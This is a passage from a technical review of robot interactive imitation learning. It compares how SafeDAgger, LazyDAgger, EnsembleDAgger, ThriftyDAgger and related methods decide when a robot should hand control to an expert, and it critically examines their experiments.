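The cloned policy drove badly alone but perfectly with the gate, which called the expert 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it. After three iterations, the novice trained with SafeDAgger drove perfectly without help, and it had improved much faster than the one trained with DAgger. These perfect results each cover at most nine laps in each traffic condition. Even if the laps were independent, 18 laps without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 15% per lap, with 95% confidence.

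The saving in queries depends on how they are counted. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, the version published the following year, reports that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries as SafeDAgger. That ratio comes from the last iteration, with 390,000 queries against 10,000. Over all three iterations it is at most about 17. Most of the difference comes from labels that DAgger collected and then discarded. With a program as the expert, one could draw the random sample first and query only those states, and DAgger would then need no more labels than SafeDAgger. The experiment does support the narrower but still valuable claim that the novice learned more from 70,000 labels on states the classifier flagged than from 70,000 on random states.

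Zhang and Cho's results show much less about human experts. Their expert was a program, which could take over within a thirtieth of a second, give control back just as fast, and repeat this without tiring. An expert share of 7.11% amounts to about four seconds per minute. A driver might cope with that in one stretch, but could not if it were split into 128 separate frames. Zhang and Cho counted queries, not changes of control, so their results don't distinguish these cases. Human steering also varies from moment to moment, and a tolerance of 2.5% might flag some of that variation as disagreement.

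Reaction time is the most obvious obstacle. Zhang and Cho ran one more test in which the classifier predicted disagreement a second ahead, and they report a similar trend. Ten years later, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) notes that work on robot-run gates has focused on whether the expert is needed and rarely examined the timing of the takeover separately.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a network to output +1 for novice actions that differ from the expert's by more than a threshold, and −1 for the expert's own actions. A second training term, borrowed from reinforcement learning, spreads high values back to the states that lead up to a disagreement, so the robot can ask for help before it goes wrong. The output falls as the novice comes to match the expert, so the robot asks for help less often without anyone adjusting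 a schedule.

### Why one threshold makes control flicker

SafeDAgger uses the same classifier and threshold to decide when to give the expert control and when to return it to the novice. Suppose a car drifts and the expert steers it back for one step. The car is now in a slightly more familiar state, so the predicted discrepancy falls just below $\tau$, and the novice takes over and drifts again. Prediction errors make this worse, because a single state misclassified as safe ends the intervention.

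This matters because changing over takes time. Hoque and colleagues, in the LazyDAgger paper, define the supervisor's burden in an episode as

$$B = L\,C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of changes of control, $D$ is the number of actions the human performs, and $L$ is the time one change takes, measured in actions. They count changes in both directions, so a completed intervention contributes two. Ten interventions of two actions each cost $20L+20$, while two interventions of ten actions each cost $4L+20$. If $L=5$, that is 120 against 40 for the same number of human actions.

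LazyDAgger makes three changes to SafeDAgger.

- It gives control back only when the discrepancy falls below a second, stricter threshold. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it for the same reason, switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one.
- It stops predicting while the human is in control. The human's action is then available at every step, so the software can compare it with the action the novice would have taken and compute the true discrepancy.
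- During training, it adds random noise to the expert's actions before the robot executes them, while recording the expert's intended action as the label. The robot then passes through a wider range of states near the one that caused trouble, and the expert labels those as well.

A short trace shows the effect of the first change. Suppose both methods call the expert at a discrepancy of 0.5 or more, LazyDAgger returns control to the robot after a discrepancy below 0.2, and the classifier is always right. The trace uses the same discrepancies for both methods, though in a real run they would depend on whether the robot or the expert was in control.

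| Step | Discrepancy | In control, one threshold | In control, LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Novice | Novice |
| 2 | 0.6 | Expert | Expert |
| 3 | 0.4 | Novice | Expert |
| 4 | 0.6 | Expert | Expert |
| 5 | 0.4 | Novice | Expert |
| 6 | 0.7 | Expert | Expert |
| 7 | 0.3 | Novice | Expert |
| 8 | 0.1 | Novice | Expert |
| 9 | 0.2 | Novice | Novice |
| 10 | 0.3 | Novice | Novice |

With one threshold, control changes hands six times and the expert performs three actions, for a burden of $6L+3$. With LazyDAgger, control changes hands twice and the expert performs seven actions, for a burden of $2L+7$. LazyDAgger therefore has the lower burden when $L$ is greater than 1, meaning a changeover takes longer than a single action. Hoque and colleagues call this break-even value the cutoff latency and report it for each of their experiments.

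### LazyDAgger's experiments

The first tests used three simulated walking robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant. A program trained by reinforcement learning served as the expert, and each novice began with 4,000 recorded state-action pairs. Compared with SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger cut changes of control by 79% on HalfCheetah, 56% on Walker2D and 46% on Ant, and its novices performed at least as well as those of every other method tested. LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger each needed roughly a tenth as many expert actions as DAgger.

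The cutoff latencies were 0 actions for HalfCheetah, 4.3 for Walker2D and 7.6 for Ant. On Ant, SafeDAgger used far fewer expert actions, but its novice also did worse, probably because its interventions ended too early. At 30 actions per second, 7.6 actions last a quarter of a second, and no person could stop other work and take over a robot that quickly. The extra expert actions would therefore almost always be worthwhile when a human supervises a fast-moving robot.

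Hoque and colleagues also removed two of the changes one at a time. Going back to the classifier to end interventions hurt performance on HalfCheetah and Ant but made little difference on Walker2D. Removing the noise hurt performance on all three. The noise was large, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 on HalfCheetah for actions between −1 and 1. The expert here was a program, and a human expert might well be bothered by a robot that distorted their commands this much.

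The next test was smoothing a crumpled cloth in simulation. The novice had learned on one fabric and had to adapt to another with different stiffness and colour. The expert was a program that pulled corners into place. LazyDAgger smoothed the cloth about as well as SafeDAgger, with fewer changes of control but more expert actions. The cutoff latency was 1.5.

Only the last experiment involved a physical robot and a human expert. An ABB YuMi industrial robot, using one arm, had to smooth a piece of fabric, align its corners and fold it into a triangle. The human helped by clicking on an image where the gripper should pick up the cloth and dragging to where it should pull. The novice had learned from 20 demonstrations and was not trained further, so the experiment compared how well the two gates helped a fixed policy. Each method had ten attempts.

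| | Cloning alone | SafeDAgger's gate | LazyDAgger's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Changes of control, all attempts | none | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | none | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

The human took nine more actions, but control changed hands 32 fewer times, so the cutoff latency was only 0.28. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures came from reaching the 15-action limit. The human would start to fix the cloth, the gate would return control too soon, and the novice would make little progress.

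The settings in the paper's appendix suggest that hysteresis did not produce this result. Both fabric experiments used the same threshold for giving control back as for calling the expert. The physical experiment also used no noise, so its improvement must come from using the true discrepancy during interventions, apart from any luck over ten attempts. The walking tasks did use a stricter threshold for giving control back, but performance and burden changed fairly little when Hoque and colleagues varied it. The evidence for hysteresis, LazyDAgger's best-known feature, is thus weaker than the evidence for looking at what the human is doing. Later descriptions can obscure this. For example, *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) describes both of LazyDAgger's thresholds as applying to the classifier's prediction.

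LazyDAgger's two failures on the physical robot, and the other three of SafeDAgger's, happened because the classifier did not call the human even though the true discrepancy was high. This occurred in five of 20 attempts. A better rule for ending interventions would not have prevented these failures, because no intervention had begun.

Newer systems add a further safeguard against flicker. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares the robot's planned movements with those recorded at visually similar moments in its training data. It uses separate thresholds for handing control to the expert and for returning it to the robot, and control changes hands only after several consecutive evaluations indicate a switch. Waiting this way can miss disagreements that come and go quickly. In the trace above, a rule that waited for two consecutive readings of 0.5 or more would never call the expert,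 even though the discrepancy crossed that threshold three times in five steps. AutoIntervene reduces this problem by averaging its recent scores for the planned movements.

### Asking only about the weakest manoeuvres

Selective SafeDAgger, from *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2020), saves labels in another way. It replaces the safe-or-unsafe classifier with one that has seven classes, one for safe driving and six for unsafe driving (left, right or straight, each at low or high speed). Before each iteration, the algorithm measures the gap between the novice and the expert in each class. The expert then labels mainly the two classes where the gap is largest, while the novice keeps control in unsafe classes where its average error is small.

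Bicer and colleagues compared the selective version with SafeDAgger in AirSim, a photorealistic simulator, allowing each method 320 queries to a rule-based expert in each of ten iterations. On three unseen tracks, the selective version's average distance from the expert's actions was 13%, 34% and 10% lower than SafeDAgger's. They did not measure crashes, and the selective version deliberately lets the novice drive in some states it classifies as unsafe.

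Its choice of classes also depends on the training track. High-speed right turns received 1,892 of the 3,200 labels, while low-speed right turns received only 38. Bicer and colleagues explain that the track had few low-speed right turns, which kept that class's weakness score low. The score can therefore be low because a manoeuvre is rare in training, even if the novice has not mastered it.

### When disagreement is not danger

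The main objection to all these gates would apply even if the classifier were never wrong. In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues point out that a large discrepancy may be fine while a gripper moves through free space but not while it is trying to grasp something. Suppose the gripper can be 50 millimetres off course as it approaches a part but only 2 millimetres off when it closes. With a 2-millimetre threshold, the robot would repeatedly call the human during the approach when it didn't need help, while a 50-millimetre threshold would leave the novice in control even when it was far enough off to miss the part.

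Menda and colleagues had likewise argued that, for driving near walls, a single $\tau$ is too strict far from danger or too lax close to it. They also pointed out that in a state the novice has never seen, its action may match the expert's by chance, and the gate then leaves it in control where its next action could be anything. In their experiments, a gate based on doubt did better than one based on discrepancy. They gave the discrepancy gate the true discrepancy at every step, so a better classifier would not have improved its result.

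Several experiments, including that one, use the name "SafeDAgger" for something other than Zhang and Cho's classifier. *ASkDAgger* (2025) uses it for a rule based on a network's estimate of the value of an action, which is closer to predicting success than disagreement. A poor score for SafeDAgger in a later comparison may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

Letting $\tau$ vary with the situation would mean specifying how much precision each situation needs, and discrepancy is appealing because it requires no such knowledge. To decide when to call the expert, Lemmel and colleagues replace discrepancy with a tube around the states that the expert is likely to visit at each moment of the task, which they compute before training starts. The novice may act differently from the expert as long as it stays well inside the tube. This allows harmless disagreement, but the tube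 does not show how precise an action has to be, and the method depends on knowing how far through the task the robot is.

Discrepancy has lasted better as a rule for ending interventions than for starting them. During an intervention, the human is already acting, so the software can measure the disagreement instead of predicting it. ThriftyDAgger calls the expert on other grounds but checks the true discrepancy before it returns control to the robot. The method of Cai and colleagues makes the same check, although it calls the expert when a learned model predicts disagreement.

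## Does disagreement within an ensemble show when a robot should not act?

Disagreement within an ensemble often indicates that a robot has reached a state unlike those in its training data. If the expert stayed well away from danger during the demonstrations, an unfamiliar state is also more likely to be dangerous. In simulation, gates that use ensemble disagreement have worked better than gates that use discrepancy. But several networks can agree on the same wrong action, and the gate then fails to detect the error.

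### Earlier tests of familiarity

Robots were asking for help in unfamiliar states before DAgger existed. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), a robot ran two tests before each action. The current state had to be close to a state in the training data, within three times the average distance between a data point and its nearest neighbour. The robot's classifier also had to be confident in its choice of action. If either test failed, the robot paused and asked its teacher what to do. The distance test was needed because a classifier can be confident far from its data. If the training states form a ring, for instance, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle.

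On a simulated motorway, a car using these two tests stopped asking for help after 504 demonstrations, while a teacher who chose the demonstrations unaided needed 1,300. But the car still spent 1.9% of its time in contact with other cars, typically because it had merged too close to one, so the tests had missed some states in which it was confident but wrong. The collisions stopped only when the teacher also watched the car drive and corrected its mistakes, which brought the total to 703 demonstrations.

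MMD-IL, from Kim and Pineau's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning* (2013), compares the current state with whole data sets instead of single neighbours. When the distance exceeds one threshold, the robot queries the expert, who takes over only if the robot's action also differs from the expert's by more than a second threshold. MMD-IL therefore lets the novice act if the state is familiar or its action is close to the expert's, whereas the later EnsembleDAgger requires both. Kim and Pineau tested MMD-IL on a robotic wheelchair that had to pass a pedestrian in a narrow corridor. For the pedestrian's safety, they set the distance threshold to zero, so the wheelchair consulted its operator at every step and the familiarity test did not affect who was in control.

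SHIV, which Laskey (2018) describes in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, uses a one-class support vector machine to draw a boundary around most of the training states. The expert labels states outside the boundary and states close to ones the novice has already got wrong. SHIV needed 71% fewer labels than DAgger to reach about the same performance in a driving simulator, and 64% fewer in a simulated grasping task with a human expert. The novice keeps control throughout, so SHIV does not protect the robot.

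### Why networks disagree away from their data

An ensemble can test whether a state is familiar without measuring its distance from other states. Engineers train several networks on the same labels, starting each from different random weights. Near a labelled state, training pulls the networks' outputs towards the same answer. Far from the labelled states, nothing pulls the outputs together, so each depends on its network's starting weights.

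For example, $x$ and $x^3$ both pass through the points $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. At $x=0.9$ they give fairly close values, 0.90 and 0.73, but at $x=2$ they give 2 and 8. Someone who knows only the three points cannot tell which function is right at $x=2$, but can tell from the gap that the points do not determine the value there.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed separately trained networks as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. Menda and colleagues used them in place of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data but which requires a lot of computation when there are many data points or many inputs.

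Such an ensemble mainly captures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. More labels reduce this uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the task itself, such as a noisy sensor or an expert whose hand shakes. A gate mostly needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it has to recognise states the novice has not been trained on.

### EnsembleDAgger's rule

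In EnsembleDAgger, $K$ networks each propose an action $a_k$. The novice's action is their mean, $\bar a$, and its doubt is their variance. For a single number such as a steering angle,

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2.$$

The novice acts only if it passes both a discrepancy test and a doubt test,

$$\lVert\bar a-a_{\text{exp}}\rVert^2\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2\le\chi,$$

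where $a_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's action. Otherwise the expert acts. The table applies the rule to three made-up cases with five networks, $\tau=0.2$ and $\chi=0.02$.

| Proposed actions | Mean | Doubt | Expert's action | Discrepancy | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09, 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.0002 | 0.15 | 0.0016 | Novice |
| −0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.106 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | Expert |
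| 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09, 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.0002 | 0.60 | 0.24 | Expert |

In the second row, the networks' proposals range from a sharp turn one way to a sharp turn the other, so the novice's mean action matches the expert's only by luck. A gate that tested only discrepancy would let the novice act. In the third row, the networks agree on a wrong action, and only the discrepancy test stops the novice from taking it.

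The discrepancy test requires the expert's action whenever doubt is low. When doubt is high, the rule can skip this comparison, which Menda and colleagues count as a saving, but the expert has to act then anyway, so the full rule saves few labels or none. Removing the discrepancy test would free the expert whenever doubt is low, but nothing would catch the mistake in the third row.

### From unfamiliar to dangerous

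Disagreement within the ensemble reflects what its networks have learned and does not directly measure dangers such as walls or cliffs. Menda and colleagues rely on a chain of assumptions to connect disagreement to danger.

1. Experts avoid failure and rarely go near it, so states unlike those the expert visits are more likely to be close to failure.
2. Doubt is high in states unlike those in the training data, so it can stand in for closeness to failure.
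3. To keep the chance of failure low, the robot's action must stay within some distance of the expert's.
4. That distance should be smaller when failure is close.
5. The permitted discrepancy should therefore shrink as doubt grows.

Two fixed thresholds are a crude version of step 5. The permitted discrepancy stays at $\tau$ until doubt reaches $\chi$, then drops to zero. Menda and colleagues also tried making the permitted discrepancy inversely proportional to doubt, but preferred two thresholds that a user can easily interpret. They offer no method for choosing them.

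Step 1 is about the states an expert prefers, while step 2 is about the states in the training data. These two sets are the same after the initial demonstrations, but DAgger then adds every state the robot reaches, including any close to a wall. Once the expert has labelled a few of those, the networks will tend to agree there and doubt will fall, even though the states are just as close to the wall as before. The labels are meant to teach the novice to steer away from the wall, and it may now know how, but low doubt no longer means that the robot has plenty of room for error.

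Disagreement can also fail to reveal danger when the dangerous states are familiar. Some tasks have what Menda and colleagues call bottleneck states, where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal, so the training data includes dangerous states from the beginning. Calling the expert unnecessarily in an unfamiliar but harmless state, such as an empty car park, is a less serious error.

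### The pendulum experiments

Menda and colleagues first compared the doubt and discrepancy gates on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to hold upright. A pendulum's state is an angle and a speed, so they could map the states in which each gate let the novice act. The motor had limited strength, so the expert, a control program, could not bring the pendulum back upright from every state. A run failed if the pendulum left the region from which the expert could recover.

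The novice was an ensemble of ten networks. For the first comparison, Menda and colleagues gave both gates permitted sets of the same size, measured as a share of the states on a grid. They increased that size steadily with each epoch, which is one round of acting and retraining. Before each run, they used a search to find the values of $\chi$ and $\tau$ that would produce the chosen size.

The doubt gate let the novice act in states clustered around the labelled ones. The expert took over when the pendulum reached the edge of this region, so each run added useful new states without entering dangerous ones. The discrepancy gate let the novice act in states scattered across the state space, including dangerous regions where the novice's action happened to match the expert's. Near the expert's own path, it rarely let the novice deviate, so the new data were hardly more informative than further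 demonstrations. After three epochs, the novice trained under the doubt gate could balance the pendulum alone from a much larger range of starting states.

Nobody could map the permitted set like this for a robot with dozens of joints and sensors, so the second comparison fixed the thresholds in advance. Menda and colleagues used $\chi=0.001$ for the doubt gate and tried both $\tau=0.1$ and $\tau=0.05$ for the discrepancy gate. They ran six epochs and repeated the experiment 30 times. The doubt gate had no failures, and its novice learned fastest. The discrepancy gate had failures at both settings. The stricter setting, $\tau=0.05$, had fewer failures but slowed learning.

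At these settings, however, the sets of states where the discrepancy gate let the novice act were many times larger than the doubt gate's, which may explain part of the difference in failures. Strictness alone does not explain why the doubt gate's novice also learned faster, so that result is better evidence that doubt selects the right states. A still smaller $\tau$ might have eliminated the discrepancy gate's failures too, but the trend suggests that its novice would have learned even less.

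With 95% confidence, no failures in 30 runs rules out only failure rates above about 10% in any one epoch. Pooling all six epochs gives 180 runs and lowers the limit for the average rate to about 1.7%. But this assumes the runs are independent, which they may not be, because each novice in a series learns from the same accumulating data as the one before.

### The HalfCheetah experiment

The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner also used in the LazyDAgger experiments. The novice was an ensemble of five networks, and the expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning. Each experiment had seven epochs, each adding one run of at most 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried five values of $\chi$, five of $\tau$ and five pairs of the two, and repeated each setting 100 times.

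The experiment used two scores, both of which rewarded distance travelled. The novice's score when running alone shows how well it had learned. The combined score for the novice and expert under the gate shows how much the novice's actions had disrupted the run. A looser threshold generally raises the first score but lowers the second.

The doubt gate Pareto-dominated the discrepancy gate, meaning that it produced a better novice for the same loss in the team's score. Requiring both tests made the team more cautious and always raised its score, but it produced a better novice than the doubt gate alone at only one of the five pairs, $\tau=0.5$ with $\chi=0.05$, and then only slightly.

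The HalfCheetah experiment measured safety only by the team's score. Menda and colleagues had no definition of failure for HalfCheetah, so a low score could mean a fall that would wreck a real robot or just a slow run. The pendulum experiment measured failures that the expert could not undo, but on a much simpler system. Neither experiment involved a human expert or a physical robot.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

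Laskey's more basic objection is that disagreement only shows how estimators trained on old data behave on new data, and each round of retraining sends the robot to states that the old data did not cover. Laskey cites earlier work in which using disagreement to choose which examples to label did worse than choosing them at random when the training and test data came from different distributions.

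To test this, Laskey trained three classifiers, each on a different 80% of the first demonstrations, and let a novice drive on 50 simulated tracks. The classifiers agreed on many risky states and missed a larger share of them than SHIV's boundary did. This may be partly because the classifiers were linear and chose among only three steering commands, so they could all pick "left" at any distance from the data. Neural networks are more flexible and should disagree more. Even so, the experiment shows that training on different samples does not guarantee disagreement in unfamiliar states.

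Neural networks can also agree more than expected. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) studies a method that penalises a learner for entering states where an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, set at a high quantile of the disagreement on the expert's own data. For one of the two kinds of learner, disagreement often stayed below the threshold, and the reward was positive almost everywhere. A gate with the same threshold would hardly ever have handed control to the expert. That would be acceptable if the learner had stayed close to the demonstrations, but the ensemble's disagreement alone cannot show whether it had.

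Cai and colleagues show both kinds of error in one simulated drive. The ensemble's variance failed to predict a safety violation, and later it triggered a request for help while the car was driving correctly. They chose this drive to motivate their own method, so it doesn't show how often these errors happen.

### One network with dropout

Before *EnsembleDAgger*, the same three researchers measured uncertainty with a single network in *DropoutDAgger*. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. If dropout stays on after training, the same observation produces a different action each time, and the spread of those actions serves as a measure of uncertainty.

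DropoutDAgger also combines doubt and discrepancy into one test. It samples $N$ actions from the novice and lets the novice act if at least a share $p$ of them fall within a distance $\tau$ of the expert's action. Suppose the samples are the five scattered actions from the earlier table, the expert's action is 0.05, $\tau=0.2$ and $p=0.6$. Only one of the five, 0.1, is close enough, so the share is 0.2 and the expert acts, even though the average of the five almost equals the expert's action.

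On HalfCheetah, the novice and expert under this gate together scored about as well as the expert alone, while every other method that let the novice act lowered the team's score. The novice learned about as fast as it did with those methods. Both results held when the experimenters added noise to the novice's observations, which made learning harder for every method.

A second test simulated a car leaving a room 100 metres wide through a 20-metre exit. The expert knew the car's exact position, but the novice had only very noisy distance readings. DropoutDAgger kept the team's score at the expert's level and produced the best novice. The discrepancy gate was just as safe, but its novice learned less.

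Menda and colleagues then compared ways of estimating uncertainty on a simple task, fitting a wavy curve through eight points. They judged by eye that ensembles resembled a Gaussian process more closely than dropout did. A plain ensemble also needed only 300 passes through the data, compared with 2,400 for dropout, although each of its ten networks had to make all 300. They therefore used ensembles in EnsembleDAgger. However, they rescaled each method's uncertainty to the same overall size for the plots, so the comparison shows where each method is most uncertain but not whether the amount is right, and a gate with a fixed threshold depends on both.

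### Using doubt to choose labels

*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses disagreement to reduce the number of labels the expert must provide, and leaves the novice in control. After the novice completes a run, the expert labels only a fixed share of the visited states, those where the novice's dropout samples have the highest variance.

The DADAgger paper tests its method on a car-racing game, with five runs of up to ten iterations at each setting. When the expert labelled 20% of the states, every DADAgger run produced a policy that could complete a lap, but only two of the five runs that chose states at random did. At 40%, every run succeeded with either method, probably because successive frames are so alike that skipping some makes little difference. The results at 10% are unclear because the paper's text reports that random selection always failed, while its table gives a 40%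 success rate. On HalfCheetah, DADAgger matched DAgger with a tenth of the labels, though neither reached the expert's level.

Haridas and colleagues also started DADAgger with no demonstrations. After 50 iterations it had collected 746 labels, fewer than the 1,139 in their earlier demonstrations, and a policy trained on those labels alone could drive the track. But 30 of the 50 iterations ended in similar failures. They suggest that the network was sometimes confident and wrong, so the algorithm did not request labels for the states that mattered, and the next novice repeated the mistake. These failures only took up time in a racing game, but with a physical robot they could mean 30 similar crashes.

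### Blending actions instead of switching

*CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) makes three changes to EnsembleDAgger to adapt it to robots that are moving fast when control switches. A sudden jump from the novice's command to the expert's can throw such a robot off balance.

- It controls the size of the doubt. Nobody knows in advance how far apart the networks' outputs will be, which makes $\chi$ hard to choose. CubeDAgger adds a training term that keeps even the worst proposal within the doubt threshold of the expert's label, while preventing all the proposals from matching it exactly. Labelled states should then pass the doubt test. The term does not apply to states without labels, so disagreement there still depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate.
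- It replaces switching with a compromise. The robot executes a weighted combination of the novice's ten proposals and the expert's action, and the expert's weight grows as the proposals move away from it.
- It adds noise to the novice's actions so that the robot visits a wider range of states. The noise drifts slowly instead of jumping at every step, which makes the robot easier for a person to control.

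Kobayashi tested CubeDAgger on three simulated robots, repeating each condition with 21 random seeds. EnsembleDAgger with a loose discrepancy limit caused large drops in performance during training. A strict limit prevented the drops, but the resulting policies were less robust to disturbances. CubeDAgger produced more robust policies than either version of EnsembleDAgger, with smaller drops during training than the loose limit caused.

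Next, a person taught a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net attached to its body. With EnsembleDAgger and the loose limit, the novice kept control early in an episode and moved wrongly. The operator had to exaggerate commands to make the discrepancy large enough to trigger a switch. When control switched, the exaggerated command took effect at once and the robot hit walls. A stricter limit might have helped, but Kobayashi did not try one on the physical robot. A version of CubeDAgger with rapidly changing noise avoided the sudden switches but shook the camera image so much that the operator got motion sickness.

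The full CubeDAgger completed three trials of 30 one-minute episodes each, in which the operator and robot together missed only two balls. The trained policies then scooped all three balls on their own in eight of 15 attempts. Kobayashi stopped testing each of the other two methods after one trial because they were so tiring to use, so the comparison between methods rests on little data. CubeDAgger makes supervision more comfortable but doesn't shorten it, because the operator must still give a command at every step, 30 times a second.

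If the novice would pass an obstacle on the left and the expert on the right, blending their actions may steer the robot straight into it. EnsembleDAgger's mean action has the same weakness, and Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly has one way of acting in each state.

### What several networks cost

The computing needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to the number of networks. Menda and colleagues used tiny networks, ten for the pendulum but only five for HalfCheetah to save simulation time. Ten copies of a large vision-language-action model would need ten times the memory and ten times the computing per step, and a robot that must act 30 times a second may not have enough of either.

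Doubt is less reliable when the ensemble has fewer networks. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and that in some unfamiliar state the outputs of independently trained networks follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.1, five times the threshold. An ensemble of five would still pass the doubt test there about 9% of the time, because its outputs happened to be close together. An ensemble of ten would pass about 0.9% of the time. Running the same five networks again in that state would not help, because their outputs would stay the same until the next retraining.

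Dropout avoids training several networks but still needs many passes through one network to estimate uncertainty, 10 or 25 in the DADAgger experiments. CubeDAgger uses one network with ten separate output layers and shares most of the other layers, which adds little computation. Both methods also make the predictions less independent. If the shared layers fail to detect an obstacle, none of the ten outputs will account for it, and they may well agree. Haridas and colleagues consider some independence between predictors essential, because a shared bias makes them agree in the states where the gate needs them to disagree.

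## How does ThriftyDAgger decide when to ask for help?

ThriftyDAgger asks for help when the robot is in an unfamiliar state, or when a learned estimate puts its chance of finishing the task low. It returns control to the robot only when the robot's action is close to the human's and the estimated risk of failure is low. The user sets a budget for how often the robot may ask, and the algorithm uses that budget to set the novelty and risk thresholds for asking. The budget does not limit how long the human helps each time.

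### Familiar states that are still hard

A robot may have seen many demonstrations of threading a ring over a peg and still fail at it. Because the state is familiar, the networks in an ensemble tend to predict similar actions, and a gate that tests only for familiarity leaves the robot in control. Hoque and colleagues give two other examples of such bottlenecks: bringing a fork close to someone's mouth and placing an object on a shelf without disturbing nearby objects.

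EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy test could catch a wrong action at a bottleneck, but it requires the human's action at every step. ThriftyDAgger instead adds a risk estimate that the robot's software can compute without the human. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning and Interactive Imitation Learning*, Brown, one of ThriftyDAgger's developers, distinguishes states that are "novel (and risky)" from those that are "risky (but not novel)", and the risk estimate is meant to catch the second kind.

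In the main test task, a simulated robot arm has 175 steps to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. On their project page, Hoque and colleagues show two episodes from early in training. In one, the gripper missed the ring and ended up in a state novel enough to trigger a request for help. In the other, the ring started in an awkward position for the novice, and the risk estimate triggered the request.

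### Novelty

ThriftyDAgger's novice is an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a bootstrapped sample of the human's data. Such a sample usually consists of state-action pairs drawn at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the original pairs, so the networks learn from somewhat different data.

An action in the ring task has five components: movement along three axes, rotation about the vertical axis, and opening or closing the gripper. The software computes the variance among the networks' proposals for each component, then averages the variances:

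$$\text{Novelty}(x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2(x),$$

where $d$ is the number of components and $\sigma_j^2(x)$ is the variance for component $j$ in state $x$. Suppose the variance is 0.001 for each of the four movement components, but three networks propose closing the gripper (1) and two propose opening it (−1). The gripper's variance is 0.96, and the novelty is $(4\times 0.001+0.96)/5\approx 0.19$. Averaging therefore reduces a disagreement about a single component to about a fifth of its size, and the reduction is greater for robots with more joints to control.

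The networks learn only from states in which the human was in control, so a state the robot visits repeatedly stays unfamiliar unless the human has acted there or somewhere similar. EnsembleDAgger instead adds every visited state to the networks' training data.

### Risk

To estimate risk, ThriftyDAgger trains another network as a Q-function. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function predicts the total future reward after a given action. Here the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so $Q(x_t,a_t)$ estimates the discounted probability of success if the robot takes action $a_t$ in state $x_t$ and the novice acts from then on. Risk is the complement:

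$$\text{Risk}(x,a)=1-Q(x,a).$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $Q(x_t,a_t)$ and a target,

$$y_t=G(x_t)+\bigl(1-G(x_t)\bigr)\,\gamma\,Q\bigl(x_{t+1},\pi_{\text{nov}}(x_{t+1})\bigr).$$

- $G(x_t)$ is 1 if $x_t$ is a goal state and 0 otherwise. At the goal, the target is exactly 1.
- $1-G(x_t)$ removes the rest of the formula at the goal. Without it, a robot that stayed at the goal would earn another 1 at every step, and the value would no longer be a probability.
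- $Q(x_{t+1},\pi_{\text{nov}}(x_{t+1}))$ is the network's current estimate for the next state. It uses the action the novice would choose there, even if the human was in control at the time. This lets the network learn about the novice's chances from the human's data too.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which slightly lowers the value of a success for each step it takes to reach. ThriftyDAgger sets it to 0.9999.

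If the novice is certain to reach the goal in $k$ steps, the correct value of $Q$ is $0.9999^k$. At 175 steps, the longest that a run in the ring task allows, this is about 0.98. If the novice succeeds half the time from some state, $Q$ should be between 0.49 and 0.50, so it is very close to the probability of success. With a discount of 0.99, a certain success 175 steps away would have a value of only 0.17, lower than a 50% chance of success right beside the goal, so the gate would treat distance from the goal as risk.

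The target comes from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), which used it to estimate the probability that a robot would violate a safety constraint, such as by hitting a wall. The paper assumes that an episode ends at the first violation, so with a discount of 1 the value is exactly the probability of a violation. When the estimated probability exceeds a chosen limit, a learned recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to safety.

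ThriftyDAgger bases risk on the estimated probability that the robot will succeed, rather than the probability of a violation. A robot that is stuck but harmless therefore has the same risk as one that is about to break something, since neither will reach the goal. A robot that will scrape a wall on its way to the goal may have a low risk.

The published target also has no separate term for failure. If the robot is stuck and its state has stopped changing, the target is 0.9999 times the current estimate. One complete update then lowers an estimate of 0.5 only to 0.49995, and halving it would take about 6,900 complete updates. An implementation can avoid this by setting the target to zero when a run reaches its time limit without success.

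### Which data train the risk estimate

The Q-function has to learn from the novice's failures as well as from successes, and the human's data mostly show success. With the human's data alone, the network's estimates would be guesses wherever the novice's actions differ from the human's. One passage in the ThriftyDAgger paper describes the training data as transitions that the human collected, but the paper's pseudocode also uses the robot's transitions. Balakrishna (2022), in *Scalable Supervision for Safe and Efficient Online Robot Learning*, states that the data come from both.

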